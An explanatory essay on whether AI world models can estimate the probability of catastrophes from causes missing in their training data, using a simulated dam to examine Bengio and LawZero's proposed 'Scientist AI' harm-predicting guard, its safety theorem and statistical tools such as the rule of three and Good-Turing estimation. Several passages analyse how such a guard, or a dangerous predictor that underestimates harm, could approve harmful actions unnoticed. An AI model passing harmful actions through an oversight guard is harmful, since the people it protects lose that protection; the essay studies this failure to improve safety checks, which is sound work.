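# Can an AI estimate the probability of a catastrophe whose cause it has never seen? Tests in simulated worlds

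## The question and a small example world

Engineers and insurers usually estimate the probability of a disaster by counting how often similar disasters have happened. When none have happened, because the cause has never acted or the technology behind it is new, the estimate has to come from a model of how the world works. One option is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, often given an action. If the cause of a disaster is missing from the model's training data, it is not obvious what probability the model will give the disaster, or what probability it should give.

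People still need an estimate of the probability, because someone has to approve or reject an action before it is taken. If the first disaster is bad enough, there will be no later decision in which to apply what was learned. Having seen no disasters so far does not show that the probability is zero, since an impossible event and a rare one can leave identical records.

### A guard that works by predicting harm

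The question matters most for a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. Such a system is non-agentic, meaning that it answers questions and does not act to bring anything about. One of its intended uses is as a guard on AI systems that do act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) gives examples of questions the guard would answer, such as whether running a piece of source code poses a security risk, or whether steering left avoids a collision with a child crossing the road. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that the guard needs no goals for this, because a prediction of the harm an action could cause is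 enough to stop the action.

Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero aims to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the blocking rule for releasing an answer, and much the same rule would work for an action. The guard estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. For rare harms, this amounts to comparing the two probabilities by their ratio. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.69 to the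 log-odds, and so does going from one in a million to two in a million. Such a guard therefore needs small probabilities that are accurate to within some factor, which is much harder than being accurate to within a percentage point.

Suppose an action would do harm through a cause to which the predictor gives almost no probability. The two log-odds are then nearly equal, so the guard allows the action, and its logs look the same as they would for a correct approval. People notice false alarms because someone wanted the blocked action, but they don't notice a miss like this until the harm occurs.

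Bengio accepts that the guard will make errors. He told 80,000 Hours that the system should estimate how reliable its own answers are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. When a description of harm can be read in several ways, he expects the probability to move away from 0 and 1, which will usually result in a refusal. This helps whenever missing knowledge makes the system uncertain, but the system may not be uncertain about a cause that its training data never contained.

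### What the safety argument assumes about underestimated harm

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training has a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior, which comes from updating a *prior over worlds* on the whole dataset. The prior is the set of probabilities given to possible worlds before any data come in. A predictor is honest, in the paper's sense, if its answers approximate that posterior, though honest answers can still be wrong.

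The main theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm requires many underestimates that fit together. They give the example of a guard for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to wrongly pass 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to let severe harm through. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale.

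When an AI has never seen a cause of harm, the missing rule lowers its harm estimate on every query that the rule affects. This can happen without a hidden aim or a run of bad luck. Because one gap can produce ten thousand wrong answers, we can't reliably estimate the chance of getting them all by multiplying small probabilities as if the errors were independent.

The theorem would not count such a predictor as dangerous, because the paper measures danger with the posterior. A predictor's residual risk is the rise in the log-odds of harm that the *posterior* assigns to deploying it behind the guard. If the posterior assigns almost no probability to the unseen cause, both the guard and the risk measure miss the harm. The paper's notion of epistemic caution has the same limitation. It counts a failure when the predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. At a tolerance of 0.01, there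 is a failure if the predictor gives a probability of 0.004 and the posterior gives 0.02, but not if both give 0.004, whatever the true probability is.

None of this refutes Bengio and colleagues, who acknowledge the limit themselves. They exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or computing power from their argument. They also leave open whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. Finally, they require what they call guardrail adequacy, which means that even a perfect copy of the posterior, running behind the guard, must add no more than an agreed amount to the log-odds of harm over a whole deployment. Somebody has to check or assume this for each harm and each deployment. The public announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise says that the case does not by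 itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

### Causal models, and what they promise about unseen causes

The conditions that the paper places on the prior do offer some help against unseen causes. They are based on a *structural causal model*, a set of equations with random inputs, one equation per variable, that describes what happens under observation and under intervention. Each equation describes a *mechanism*, a rule by which some variables of a world determine another. One mechanism can be changed without changing the others. The variables are statements that are true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". There are far too many to list all their equations, so Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a computer program that takes any variable and returns its equation.

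Three of the paper's conditions matter here. The prior must give every causal model in the class a probability above zero, the class must contain at least one correct model, and every future variable must share its mechanism with some past variable, so that the laws governing the future already applied when the data were collected. Under these conditions, a cause that has never acted keeps some probability, because its absence from the record cannot rule out that it is rare. That probability may be very small, since the paper's intended prior favours short descriptions exponentially and a mechanism that takes long to describe starts with very little. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a real network only approximates it, and the approximation may be poor for causes that have never acted.

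Two surviving theories can fit the past equally well but predict different futures, so the AI also needs a rule for using them. In Fornasiere and colleagues' account, the Scientist AI averages over both. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), illustrates the risk of averaging with a committee whose members hold theories that all fit the data, exactly one of them correct. If only the correct member predicts harm, the others outvote that member. Listening only to whoever predicts the most harm would be safer, but then any member with a wrong theory could block any action by predicting harm.

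Their compromise is to pick the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They prove that this cautious theory's harm probability is eventually at least as high as the true one, provided that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the set of theories is countable, and the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed, and for a rare cause the number may be so large that the cause acts before it is reached.

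### Why test this in a simulator

So it is possible in theory to give a sensible probability to an unseen cause, but a trained network may not do so. This has to be tested, and historical data are poorly suited to the test. History happened only once, so if a forecaster gives a probability of 0.002 a year to a catastrophe that has not happened, we can't tell from the record whether the right figure was 0.002, 0.02 or zero. It is also hard to find a cause that is missing from a modern model's training data, because people write about possible disasters long before they happen and models are trained on that writing.

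The owner of a simulator has none of these problems. They wrote the rules and can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from them or, if the rules are too complicated, estimate it from many *rollouts*, which are runs of the simulator forward in time. They can also keep one cause out of the training data, change nothing else, and compare the model's probability with the one the rules imply. If the model fails, they can put the cause back and see whether the failure goes away. But simulated worlds are simple, so while failure in one shows that a guard has a weakness, success is weaker evidence about the outside world.

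A *catastrophe pathway* is a chain of mechanisms that ends in an outcome defined beforehand as catastrophic. A *held-out mechanism* operates in the test world but never in the training data.

### The dam

The example from here on is a world with one dam, simulated one year at a time. The catastrophe is the loss of the dam. Each year starts with a sound dam, whatever happened the year before, and all the random inputs are independent of each other and from year to year.

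| Variable | Mechanism | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| R, heavy rain | random | 0.1 |
| J, jammed gate | random | 0.05 |
| O, overtopping | O happens if R and J both happen | 0.005 |
| E, internal erosion | random | 0.002 |
| F, loss of the dam | F happens if O or E happens | follows from the rows above |

In the first pathway, heavy rain coincides with a jammed gate, and water runs over the top of the dam and destroys it. Heavy rain alone does no damage because the open gate lets the water out, and a jammed gate does no damage in an ordinary year. The second pathway is internal erosion, in which water seeping through the dam carries off material from the inside until the structure gives way. In this example world, none of the recorded variables changes before erosion destroys the dam.

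The table is a structural causal model, and it shows why observation and intervention need separate treatment. Someone who *observes* overtopping can conclude that it rained heavily that year, but someone who *causes* it by pumping water over the crest learns nothing about the rain, whose probability stays at 0.1. The model also treats actions as interventions. Suppose the operators ask to chain the gate shut for a year of repairs. Chaining it shut replaces the rule for J with "J always happens" and leaves the other rules unchanged, so the yearly probability of overtopping rises from 0.005 to 0.1, an increase that a guard ought to catch.

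A world model trains on records of 1,000 simulated years but never gets the simulation's equations. Each year's record shows whether heavy rain fell, whether the gate jammed, whether water overtopped the dam and whether the dam survived.

In one test the owner holds out the combination of rain and a jammed gate. The record has many years with rain and many with a jammed gate, but none with both. That combination is what makes the request to chain the gate shut dangerous. In the other test the owner holds out erosion. Rain and a jam now coincide at their usual rate and the record shows what follows, but the dam never fails for any other reason. Rain with a jam is a new combination of parts that the model has seen separately, while erosion is a new rule.

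An owner can produce a record without erosion in two ways. The model may see the same 1,000 rows either way, but the choice affects what the test measures. The owner can switch the erosion rule off for training and on again for the test. This breaks the condition of Bengio and colleagues that future mechanisms be shared with past ones, so a model's failure here would not count against their argument. Alternatively, the owner can leave the rule in force throughout and use a run of 1,000 years in which erosion happened not to strike. This respects the condition, but generating many runs and keeping only a clean one may break another of their conditions, that nobody curate the data adversarially.

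## What a clean record says about a cause that never acted

If the owner leaves the erosion rule in force, a record can still contain no erosion by chance. An event with probability r in each trial has probability (1−r)^N of never occurring in N independent trials. For erosion this is 0.998^1000, or about 0.135, so roughly one run in seven would contain no erosion. A cause ten times rarer would be absent from about 82% of runs.

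### Estimates from zero events

The same formula gives an upper bound on r. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets the probability of a clean record to 0.05 and solves for r. Because ln(1−r) is close to −r when r is small, and −ln(0.05) is close to 3, the bound is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 clean years, the bound is 0.003. At any higher rate, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound needs no prior, but it assumes that the years are independent and the rate is constant. It also doesn't distinguish between the rates below it, such as 0.002, 0.00002 and zero.

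A single estimate requires a prior over the rate. Under Laplace's uniform prior, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the estimate after 1,000 clean years is 1/1002, or about 0.001. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 0.0005. Both priors are meant to add as little information as possible, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two. Both also assign no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so they exclude the possibility that erosion cannot happen at all.

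Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that such priors are unrealistic as well as inconsistent. Both put half their probability on rates above 0.5, but no engineer believes there is a 50% chance that a dam's yearly risk of eroding away is that high. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among the non-informative ones, but Winkler and colleagues would rather use what people already know. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the estimate falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%. Most of that improvement comes from experience with the old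 agent, whereas a model whose training world has a single dam has no older dam to learn from.

Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire by making a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%.

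A guard that compares harm with and without an action can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an action raises the yearly probability of disaster from 0.0001 to 0.0005, which adds about 1.6 to the log-odds. If someone adds 0.003 to both probabilities to allow for unseen causes, the increase in log-odds shrinks to about 0.12, and the guard may let the action through.

### The total probability of everything unseen

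So far we have known which cause to ask about, but usually nobody does, and there may be many candidates. Painsky gives the example of a New Zealand health report that tracked 75 types of cancer. The 58 new cases in a year among Māori women and girls under 30 covered only 37 of those types. The other 38 can still occur.

The rule of three can be extended to cover k types at once, but the bound then grows with k, which may be unknown. Painsky derives a bound that holds for every unseen type at once, however many there are. For 1,000 observations, this bound is about 0.0078 for the most likely unseen type, compared with 0.003 for a single type named in advance.

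Another approach is to estimate the combined probability of all unseen types, which statisticians call the missing mass. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during wartime codebreaking, is the share of observations whose type has occurred exactly once. If an inspector logs 1,000 incidents and 12 of them are one of a kind, the estimated probability that the next incident is of a new type is 12/1000. This works because, if one incident is removed from the log, its type is missing from the remaining 999 exactly when it was one of a kind. The share of such incidents therefore estimates how often a new incident is of an unseen type.

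The estimate doesn't show which new type will occur or how severe it will be. The 1.2% could be the probability of a single cause or the combined probability of a thousand, and the result could be anything from a squeaking hinge to the loss of the dam. Estimating severity requires knowledge of the mechanisms.

In the dam world the method fails outright. A typical record without erosion has about 855 ordinary years, 95 with only heavy rain, 45 with only a jammed gate, and 5 with both, in which the dam is lost. No kind of year occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of an unseen kind of year is zero. The true probability is about 0.002, because the dam can also fail without overtopping.

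Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass to within a small relative error for every possible distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that have a fixed chance of producing identical samples, although the missing mass in one is 7/5 of that in the other. Relative error is the kind that matters for a guard that works with log-odds. Good-Turing works when there is a long tail of rare types, as with words in a language, but fails when probabilities fall off quickly, as in a world with a few common outcomes and one rare disaster.

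The method has nonetheless spread to AI testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the missing mass that holds whenever the testers decide to deploy. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations with no data to those with too little. These methods assume that test cases come from the same distribution as later use. If the owner switches erosion off for training and back on for the test, that assumption is false and the estimate doesn't account for erosion.

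### Two dam worlds

A Bayesian compares two worlds that differ only in erosion. In the first, erosion destroys the dam with probability 0.002 a year, and in the second it never happens. A record without erosion has a probability of 0.135 in the first world and is certain in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.135. (The five or so years with overtopping carry no information about erosion, because overtopping destroys the dam in those years anyway. Leaving them out changes the ratio to 0.136.) The record therefore divides the odds on the erosion world by a little more than seven.

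If the owner switched erosion off during training, a clean record is equally likely whether or not erosion will act once the test starts. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, even after a million clean years, so the record doesn't change the probability of erosion during the test.

| Prior probability of the erosion world | Estimate of erosion next year, if the rule was in force | Estimate of erosion next year, if the rule was off in training |
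|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.00024 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 |

Every estimate in the table is below the simulator's rate of 0.002, although each follows correctly from its prior. The next section covers whether a test should mark such an estimate as wrong.

The ratio of 0.135 also depends on fixing the erosion rate in advance. If the rate is unknown and we give it Laplace's uniform prior, the ratio falls to 1/1001, because most rates in that prior would have destroyed the dam within a few years. So 1,000 years without a failure is weak evidence against slow erosion but strong evidence against erosion that could have had any rate.

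### Why a perfect record may not settle what an action will do

More data would solve the counting problem as long as the erosion rule doesn't change, because erosion would eventually occur. But predicting the effect of an action can be impossible even with unlimited data. Suppose a dam's outlet is open on half of all days, its alarm sounds on half of all days, and two hidden coin flips determine both.

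In world A, the outlet opens if the first coin lands heads, and the alarm sounds if the second coin lands heads. In world B, the outlet opens if the coins match. The alarm sounds if the first coin lands heads, or if the first lands tails and the second lands heads while the outlet is open. Without intervention, that second condition is never met, because the outlet opens only when the coins match.

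In both worlds, each of the four combinations of outlet and alarm occurs on a quarter of days, so nobody could tell the worlds apart by watching. If an operator forces the outlet open, the alarm's probability stays at 1/2 in world A but rises to 3/4 in world B, where the action lets the dormant clause operate for the first time.

The *causal hierarchy theorem*, due to Elias Bareinboim and three co-authors, generalises the example. It concerns three layers of questions about a structural causal model, from lowest to highest: what we observe, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A layer collapses to a lower one if every model over the same variables that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. The theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure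 zero, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one of them.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions, whatever the causal model. They also prove that no assumption strong enough to let us draw every counterfactual conclusion from observations and experiments can be verified statistically, even with every conceivable experiment.

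*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much is missing from the observational distribution by counting the extra bits needed to specify the effects of all interventions on single variables. One of its constructions has a source variable and two layers of m variables each, with m² possible links between the layers. All the variables always equal one another, whichever links exist. With ten variables in each layer, 2^100 possible worlds look identical, and no amount of observational data can show which one is real. If someone forces a given variable in the first layer to zero, the probability that a given variable in the second layer is zero is either 1/2 or 1, but no learner can do better on average than always answering 3/4.

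Emadi also works out which assumptions shrink the gap. It shrinks to at most a constant if the random inputs are independent, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and the causal graph, which lists the variables that feed directly into each variable, is known. Without the graph, one can assume faithfulness, meaning that every statistical independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel out, but the gap can still grow in proportion to n log n for n variables. Hidden common causes can leave a gap proportional to n even when the graph is known.

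Some causal structures allow an effect to be calculated from observation alone, even when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives the standard example. The effect of smoking on cancer can be calculated this way if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs and unmeasured factors such as genes do not directly affect the tar.

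Trained networks show the same problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose ink colour was correlated with their size. Although the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind after 60,000 examples, when the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks gave it a label that didn't match its shape in 26% of cases.

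### A range in place of a number

When several answers fit the data and the accepted assumptions, a researcher can report all of them. Econometricians call this *partial identification*, which Charles Manski developed. Unlimited data would narrow a point-identified quantity to one value, but a partially identified quantity only to a range.

The test that holds out rain with a jammed gate shows how assumptions narrow the range. The target is the probability of overtopping if the operators chain the gate shut. In the record, the gate jams in 5% of years, and the dam never overtops in those years. Without causal assumptions, we can't tell what chaining the gate would do in the other 95%, so the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

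Now assume that overtopping depends only on rain and the gate, and that the gate has no influence on the weather. Heavy rain falls in one year in ten, and a jam in a dry year has always been harmless, so the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.1. It shrinks no further because the record has no year with both heavy rain and a jam. Here the test breaks Emadi's condition that every combination must have some chance of occurring. Any single estimate will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two extreme worlds. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version, measuring error as the share of questions about interventions that a learner gets wrong. In the worst case, a learner that only observes has an expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit its data.

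The true answer, 0.1, is at the top of the range. A guard that acted on the upper end would correctly refuse to let the operators chain the gate. But a guard that always did this would block almost everything, as would one that followed only the most pessimistic member of the committee in the last section. The problem is worst in the erosion test, where the range for next year runs from 0 to 1 if the owner may switch on a new rule of any strength after training.

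### Are such probabilities "canonical"?

Bayesians usually reply by weighting the worlds in the range by a prior. Bengio and colleagues prefer short descriptions, following Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which each extra bit of program length halves a world's weight. But the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. Erosion may take ten fewer bits to describe in a language with a primitive for seepage than in one that has to build it up from grains and water pressure, and that difference would multiply the weight of a world with erosion by 1,024.

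The invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory limits how much the choice of language matters. Switching between universal languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. Enough data will outweigh that change if they favour one world over another, but if the likelihood ratio is 1, more data never reduce its effect on the answer. In the table above, ten bits are roughly the difference between the first row and the last.

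One argument about AI risk uses this to support the claim that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are *non-canonical*, meaning that reasonable scientific frameworks can give different values for them from the same evidence. A framework here is a description language, which makes some futures short to describe and others long. Suppose one group of theories puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 and another at 0.01, and both predict the uneventful past equally well. A framework that gives the first group 90% of the weight yields a probability of about 0.45, while one that gives it 10% yields about 0.06. Further uneventful years change neither figure.

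New evidence may not help either, because the two people can read it in opposite ways. If an AI system finds many software flaws, one may see a growing danger and the other a growing defence. The argument still puts a limit on their disagreement, set by how hard it is to translate between the frameworks, and does not imply that any number is as good as another. The event itself is also hard to identify, because no finite stretch of history can establish that humanity has *permanently* lost its potential. A program that classifies simulated futures must therefore get some of them wrong. A simulator avoids this last problem if its owner defines the catastrophe as the loss of a dam within a year.

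A critic replied with a story about aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. Their telescopes show a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. Calling their probability of extinction unknowable would be absurd, since they know enough physics to work out what will happen. The critic thinks AI is similar, because the world is full of evidence about algorithms, economies and governments that an ideal reasoner could use to settle the question.

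The author agrees about the meteor. The event would be new to the aliens, but they would already know its mechanism because they have watched gravity and collisions elsewhere. The author answers that in the dispute over AI, people disagree about which mechanisms exist. Unlimited computing power would not help, since it cannot produce observations that tell the theories apart. The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on which way each would revise its estimate if they saw it.

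In the dam example, which of them is right depends on how detailed the record is. Rain with a jammed gate would resemble the meteor if the record gave water levels and the flow through the open gate, because a model could then work out that a wet year with no outflow sends water over the top. The actual record has only yes-or-no entries, so the model cannot calculate this and the range from 0 to 0.1 remains. The critic is right only if the data also show how the familiar parts combine.

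Erosion with the rule switched off in training exactly matches the author's case. With the rule in force, the argument is weaker. Each additional 1,000 clean years multiplies the odds on the erosion world by 0.135, so people with different priors all end up with estimates near zero, although the ratio between their estimates hardly changes. For a cause that acts once in a million years, 1,000 clean years give a likelihood ratio of 0.999, so the argument holds again for practical purposes. A precursor, such as cloudy water seeping out below the dam, would help, but this world has none.

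Applied to AI, the argument depends on the rival frameworks predicting present-day evidence about equally well and being many bits apart. Its author assumes both without measuring them. Most proposed pathways to catastrophe also have several links, and people can already study some of those links in existing systems. The argument applies fully only to the links that nobody has been able to observe.

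### Causes that nobody has thought of

All these calculations include a possible world with erosion. A reasoner who has never thought of erosion has not assigned a probability to such a world, so there is no probability to multiply by 0.135.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are regularly in this position, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists usually support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford's main examples are Darwin, Galton and Weismann, who failed to think of later theories of heredity that the evidence of their own time would have supported about as well as theirs. He infers that today's theorists probably overlook serious alternatives too, at least on fundamental questions.

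Bayesian philosophers account for the missing theories by adding one more hypothesis, "none of the above", which Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. It is easy to give it a prior, say 5%, but updating that prior requires the probability of 1,000 clean years if some unspecified other theory is true, and nobody can calculate that. It is just as hard to say how likely the dam is to fail next year if the catch-all is true. Wesley Salmon proposed leaving out the catch-all and comparing only the theories that people have formulated. This is enough for choosing between theories, but a guard needs the probability of harm, including harm from causes that nobody has formulated.

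The catch-all's weight can sometimes be estimated from past surprises. If engineers had records of several hundred dam failures with many different causes, they could use the Good-Turing method to estimate the probability that the next failure will have a new cause. The estimate would apply only to dams like those in the records. A network trained on many simulated worlds might learn to make a similar estimate if new causes turn up regularly in its training.

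Bengio and colleagues avoid the catch-all in principle by assuming that their class of causal models includes a correct one. But any causes that a real network's approximation misses are unconceived alternatives for that network.

Khanzadeh and colleagues measured what happens when a method's candidate models don't include the true one. The method runs interventions on which the candidates disagree and discards the candidates that predict wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention within a chosen limit, then certifies their shared predictions. On the digit classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and the certificates were correct whenever the true model was among the candidates. The researchers then tested networks that bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied. The method could still issue certificates for interventions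 on that unit, with no sign that they were invalid. Twenty extra interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these invalid certificates but missed the rest.

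## The right answer and how to score it

Before scoring a model's estimate, the owner of the dam world has to choose a *reference answer*, the probability to compare the estimate with. The owner knows that erosion destroys the dam with probability 0.002 a year, but the model has only a record of 1,000 years without erosion, and even a perfect reasoner with that record wouldn't answer 0.002.

### Three candidates

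Suppose that half of the possible worlds contain the erosion rule, always at a rate of 0.002 per year, and that the reasoner knows this. If the 1,000 clean years are a fair sample, they lower the probability that the rule exists from 0.5 to about 0.119 (0.135/1.135). Multiplying that by the rate gives an estimate of 0.00024 for next year. If the owner switched erosion off for training, the probability of the rule stays at 0.5 and the estimate is 0.001.

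The answer is also 0.001 if the reasoner knows that the owner deleted every year in which erosion struck and filled the gaps with other years, because such a record shows no erosion in either kind of world.

So 0.002 is right for someone who has read the equations, 0.001 for someone who knows about the filter, and 0.00024 for someone with good reason to trust the record. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call a forecast ideal *relative to an information set* if it equals the probability of the outcome given that information, as each of these answers does.

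The gap between 0.00024 and 0.001 comes entirely from how the record was made. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) illustrates this kind of effect with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner A, whose chance of survival is 1/3, asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names B. A's chance now depends on what the jailer would have said if B and C were both going to die. It is still 1/3 if he would have tossed a coin to choose between them, but rises to 1/2 if he would certainly have named B.

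A model that has no information about whether the record was filtered has to allow for the possibility. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when the procedure that selected the evidence is unknown. A Bayesian can also assign a probability to filtering. If the reasoner thinks it as likely as not that the owner filtered the record, the probability of a clean record in a world with erosion is about 0.57, the average of 1 (with filtering) and 0.135 (without). The estimate for next year is then 0.00072. It could be anywhere between 0.00024 and 0.001, depending on how likely the reasoner thinks filtering is.

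### When a test punishes correct reasoning

The easiest way to hold out a cause is to delete its rows from the record. Suppose the owner deletes the erosion years without saying so and scores two models against 0.002. One model treats the record as complete and answers 0.00024, too low by a factor of eight. The other ignores the record, multiplies the prior by the rate and answers 0.001, too low by a factor of two. The second model scores better because it ignored a thousand years of data. The first reasoned correctly, but the undisclosed deletion made its answer too low.

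The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the filter, which makes 0.001 the right answer for any model that understands what it was told. Another is to leave the training record unfiltered and switch erosion on only for the test. The record is then a true history of the training world, but the model must still be told that the test world may have rules the training world lacked. Without that warning, it will reasonably treat the rules as unchanged and answer 0.00024 again.

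The owner can also keep worlds that were clean by chance. Suppose they build 10,000 worlds, half of them with the erosion rule, run each for 1,000 years and discard every world where erosion struck. That leaves all 5,000 worlds without the rule and about 675 with it. In the following year, erosion should destroy about 1.35 of the 5,675 remaining dams, a rate of 0.00024. A model that relies on its record is now right on average.

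This works only if the owner runs each world once. If the owner reruns every erosion world until it produces a clean record, all 10,000 worlds remain in the test. Erosion should then destroy about 10 dams in the following year, so the right answer goes back to 0.001. The method is also impractical for causes that act more often. At a rate of 0.01 a year, only about one erosion world in 23,000 goes 1,000 years without erosion.

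These estimates assume a prior of one half and depend heavily on it. An owner who wants to score a model on its reasoning therefore has to tell it how common the rule is, or train it on many worlds where the rule occurs at a known frequency.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once the owner has a reference answer, they need to measure how far the model's answer is from it. The usual choice is a *proper scoring rule*, which scores probabilities so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Let q be the true probability and p the model's answer.

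If the model gives probability p, its Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so a wrong answer adds (p − q)² to the expected loss.

The logarithmic score charges −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Subtracting the expected loss of the answer q from that of the answer p leaves an excess of

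q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. When p and q are both small, it is close to q(r − 1 − ln r), where r = p/q is the factor by which the model's estimate is off.

Neither score suits rare disasters very well. If the true probability is 0.002, the Brier penalty is 0.000004 for an answer of zero and 0.0023 for an answer of 0.05, which is 576 times larger. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for zero, but only a small one for answers that are far too low. An answer 20 times too low gets a penalty of about 0.004 nats, compared with about 0.033 for one 20 times too high. Because of the factor q in the formula, the penalty for underestimating a one-in-a-million event by a given factor is also 2,000 times smaller than for this event, so common causes dominate an average over many causes.

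*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) instead uses the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. This is a proper score that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the same ratio gets the same score however rare the event is. The table compares the three scores for a true probability of 0.002.

| Answer | Excess Brier loss | Excess logarithmic loss (nats) | Itakura–Saito loss |
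|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000004 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000036 | 0.0041 | 16 |
| 0.00024 | 0.0000031 | 0.0025 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.31 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.043 | 2.3 |

An estimate of 0.0001 does better than 0.05 under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but worse under Itakura–Saito. All three scores are proper, so the best answer is the same under each, but the order of two wrong answers can differ. Since nobody expects a model to give the exact true probability, the ranking in a test of unseen causes may depend on the choice of score.

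The squared error of the logarithm isn't a proper measure, although it is simpler and might seem to suit a guard that works with log-odds. It rewards a reasoner for understating the danger. If the reasoner thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.0002, the probability of the event is the average, 0.0011, but the expected squared error of the logarithm is smallest at the geometric mean, about 0.0006.

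### Known probabilities instead of outcomes

Forecasters outside a simulator can only compare their probabilities with what happened, which takes a very long time for rare events. If the true probability is 0.002, distinguishing it from an answer of 0.0001 at two standard errors takes about 4,300 test years with the logarithmic score, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 8,000 with the Brier score. In 1,000 test years, there is roughly a one in seven chance that erosion never strikes, in which case a forecaster who answered zero scores better than one who gave the exact probability.

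If the owner of a simulator knows the true probability, they can put it into the formula for the excess loss instead of using outcomes. One comparison then replaces thousands of years of testing. Estimating the probability from rollouts, or in a game by rerunning the world from one saved state, can take a lot of computation. For a standard error of 10% of the true value, a probability of 0.002 takes about 50,000 rollouts, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million.

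Adaptive multilevel splitting can reduce that number. It runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to the disaster, copies them, and continues from there. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so keeping one in ten at each of six stages gives a probability of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted the method to the internal activations of small language models to estimate how often a given word fragment would be the model's top choice. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion.

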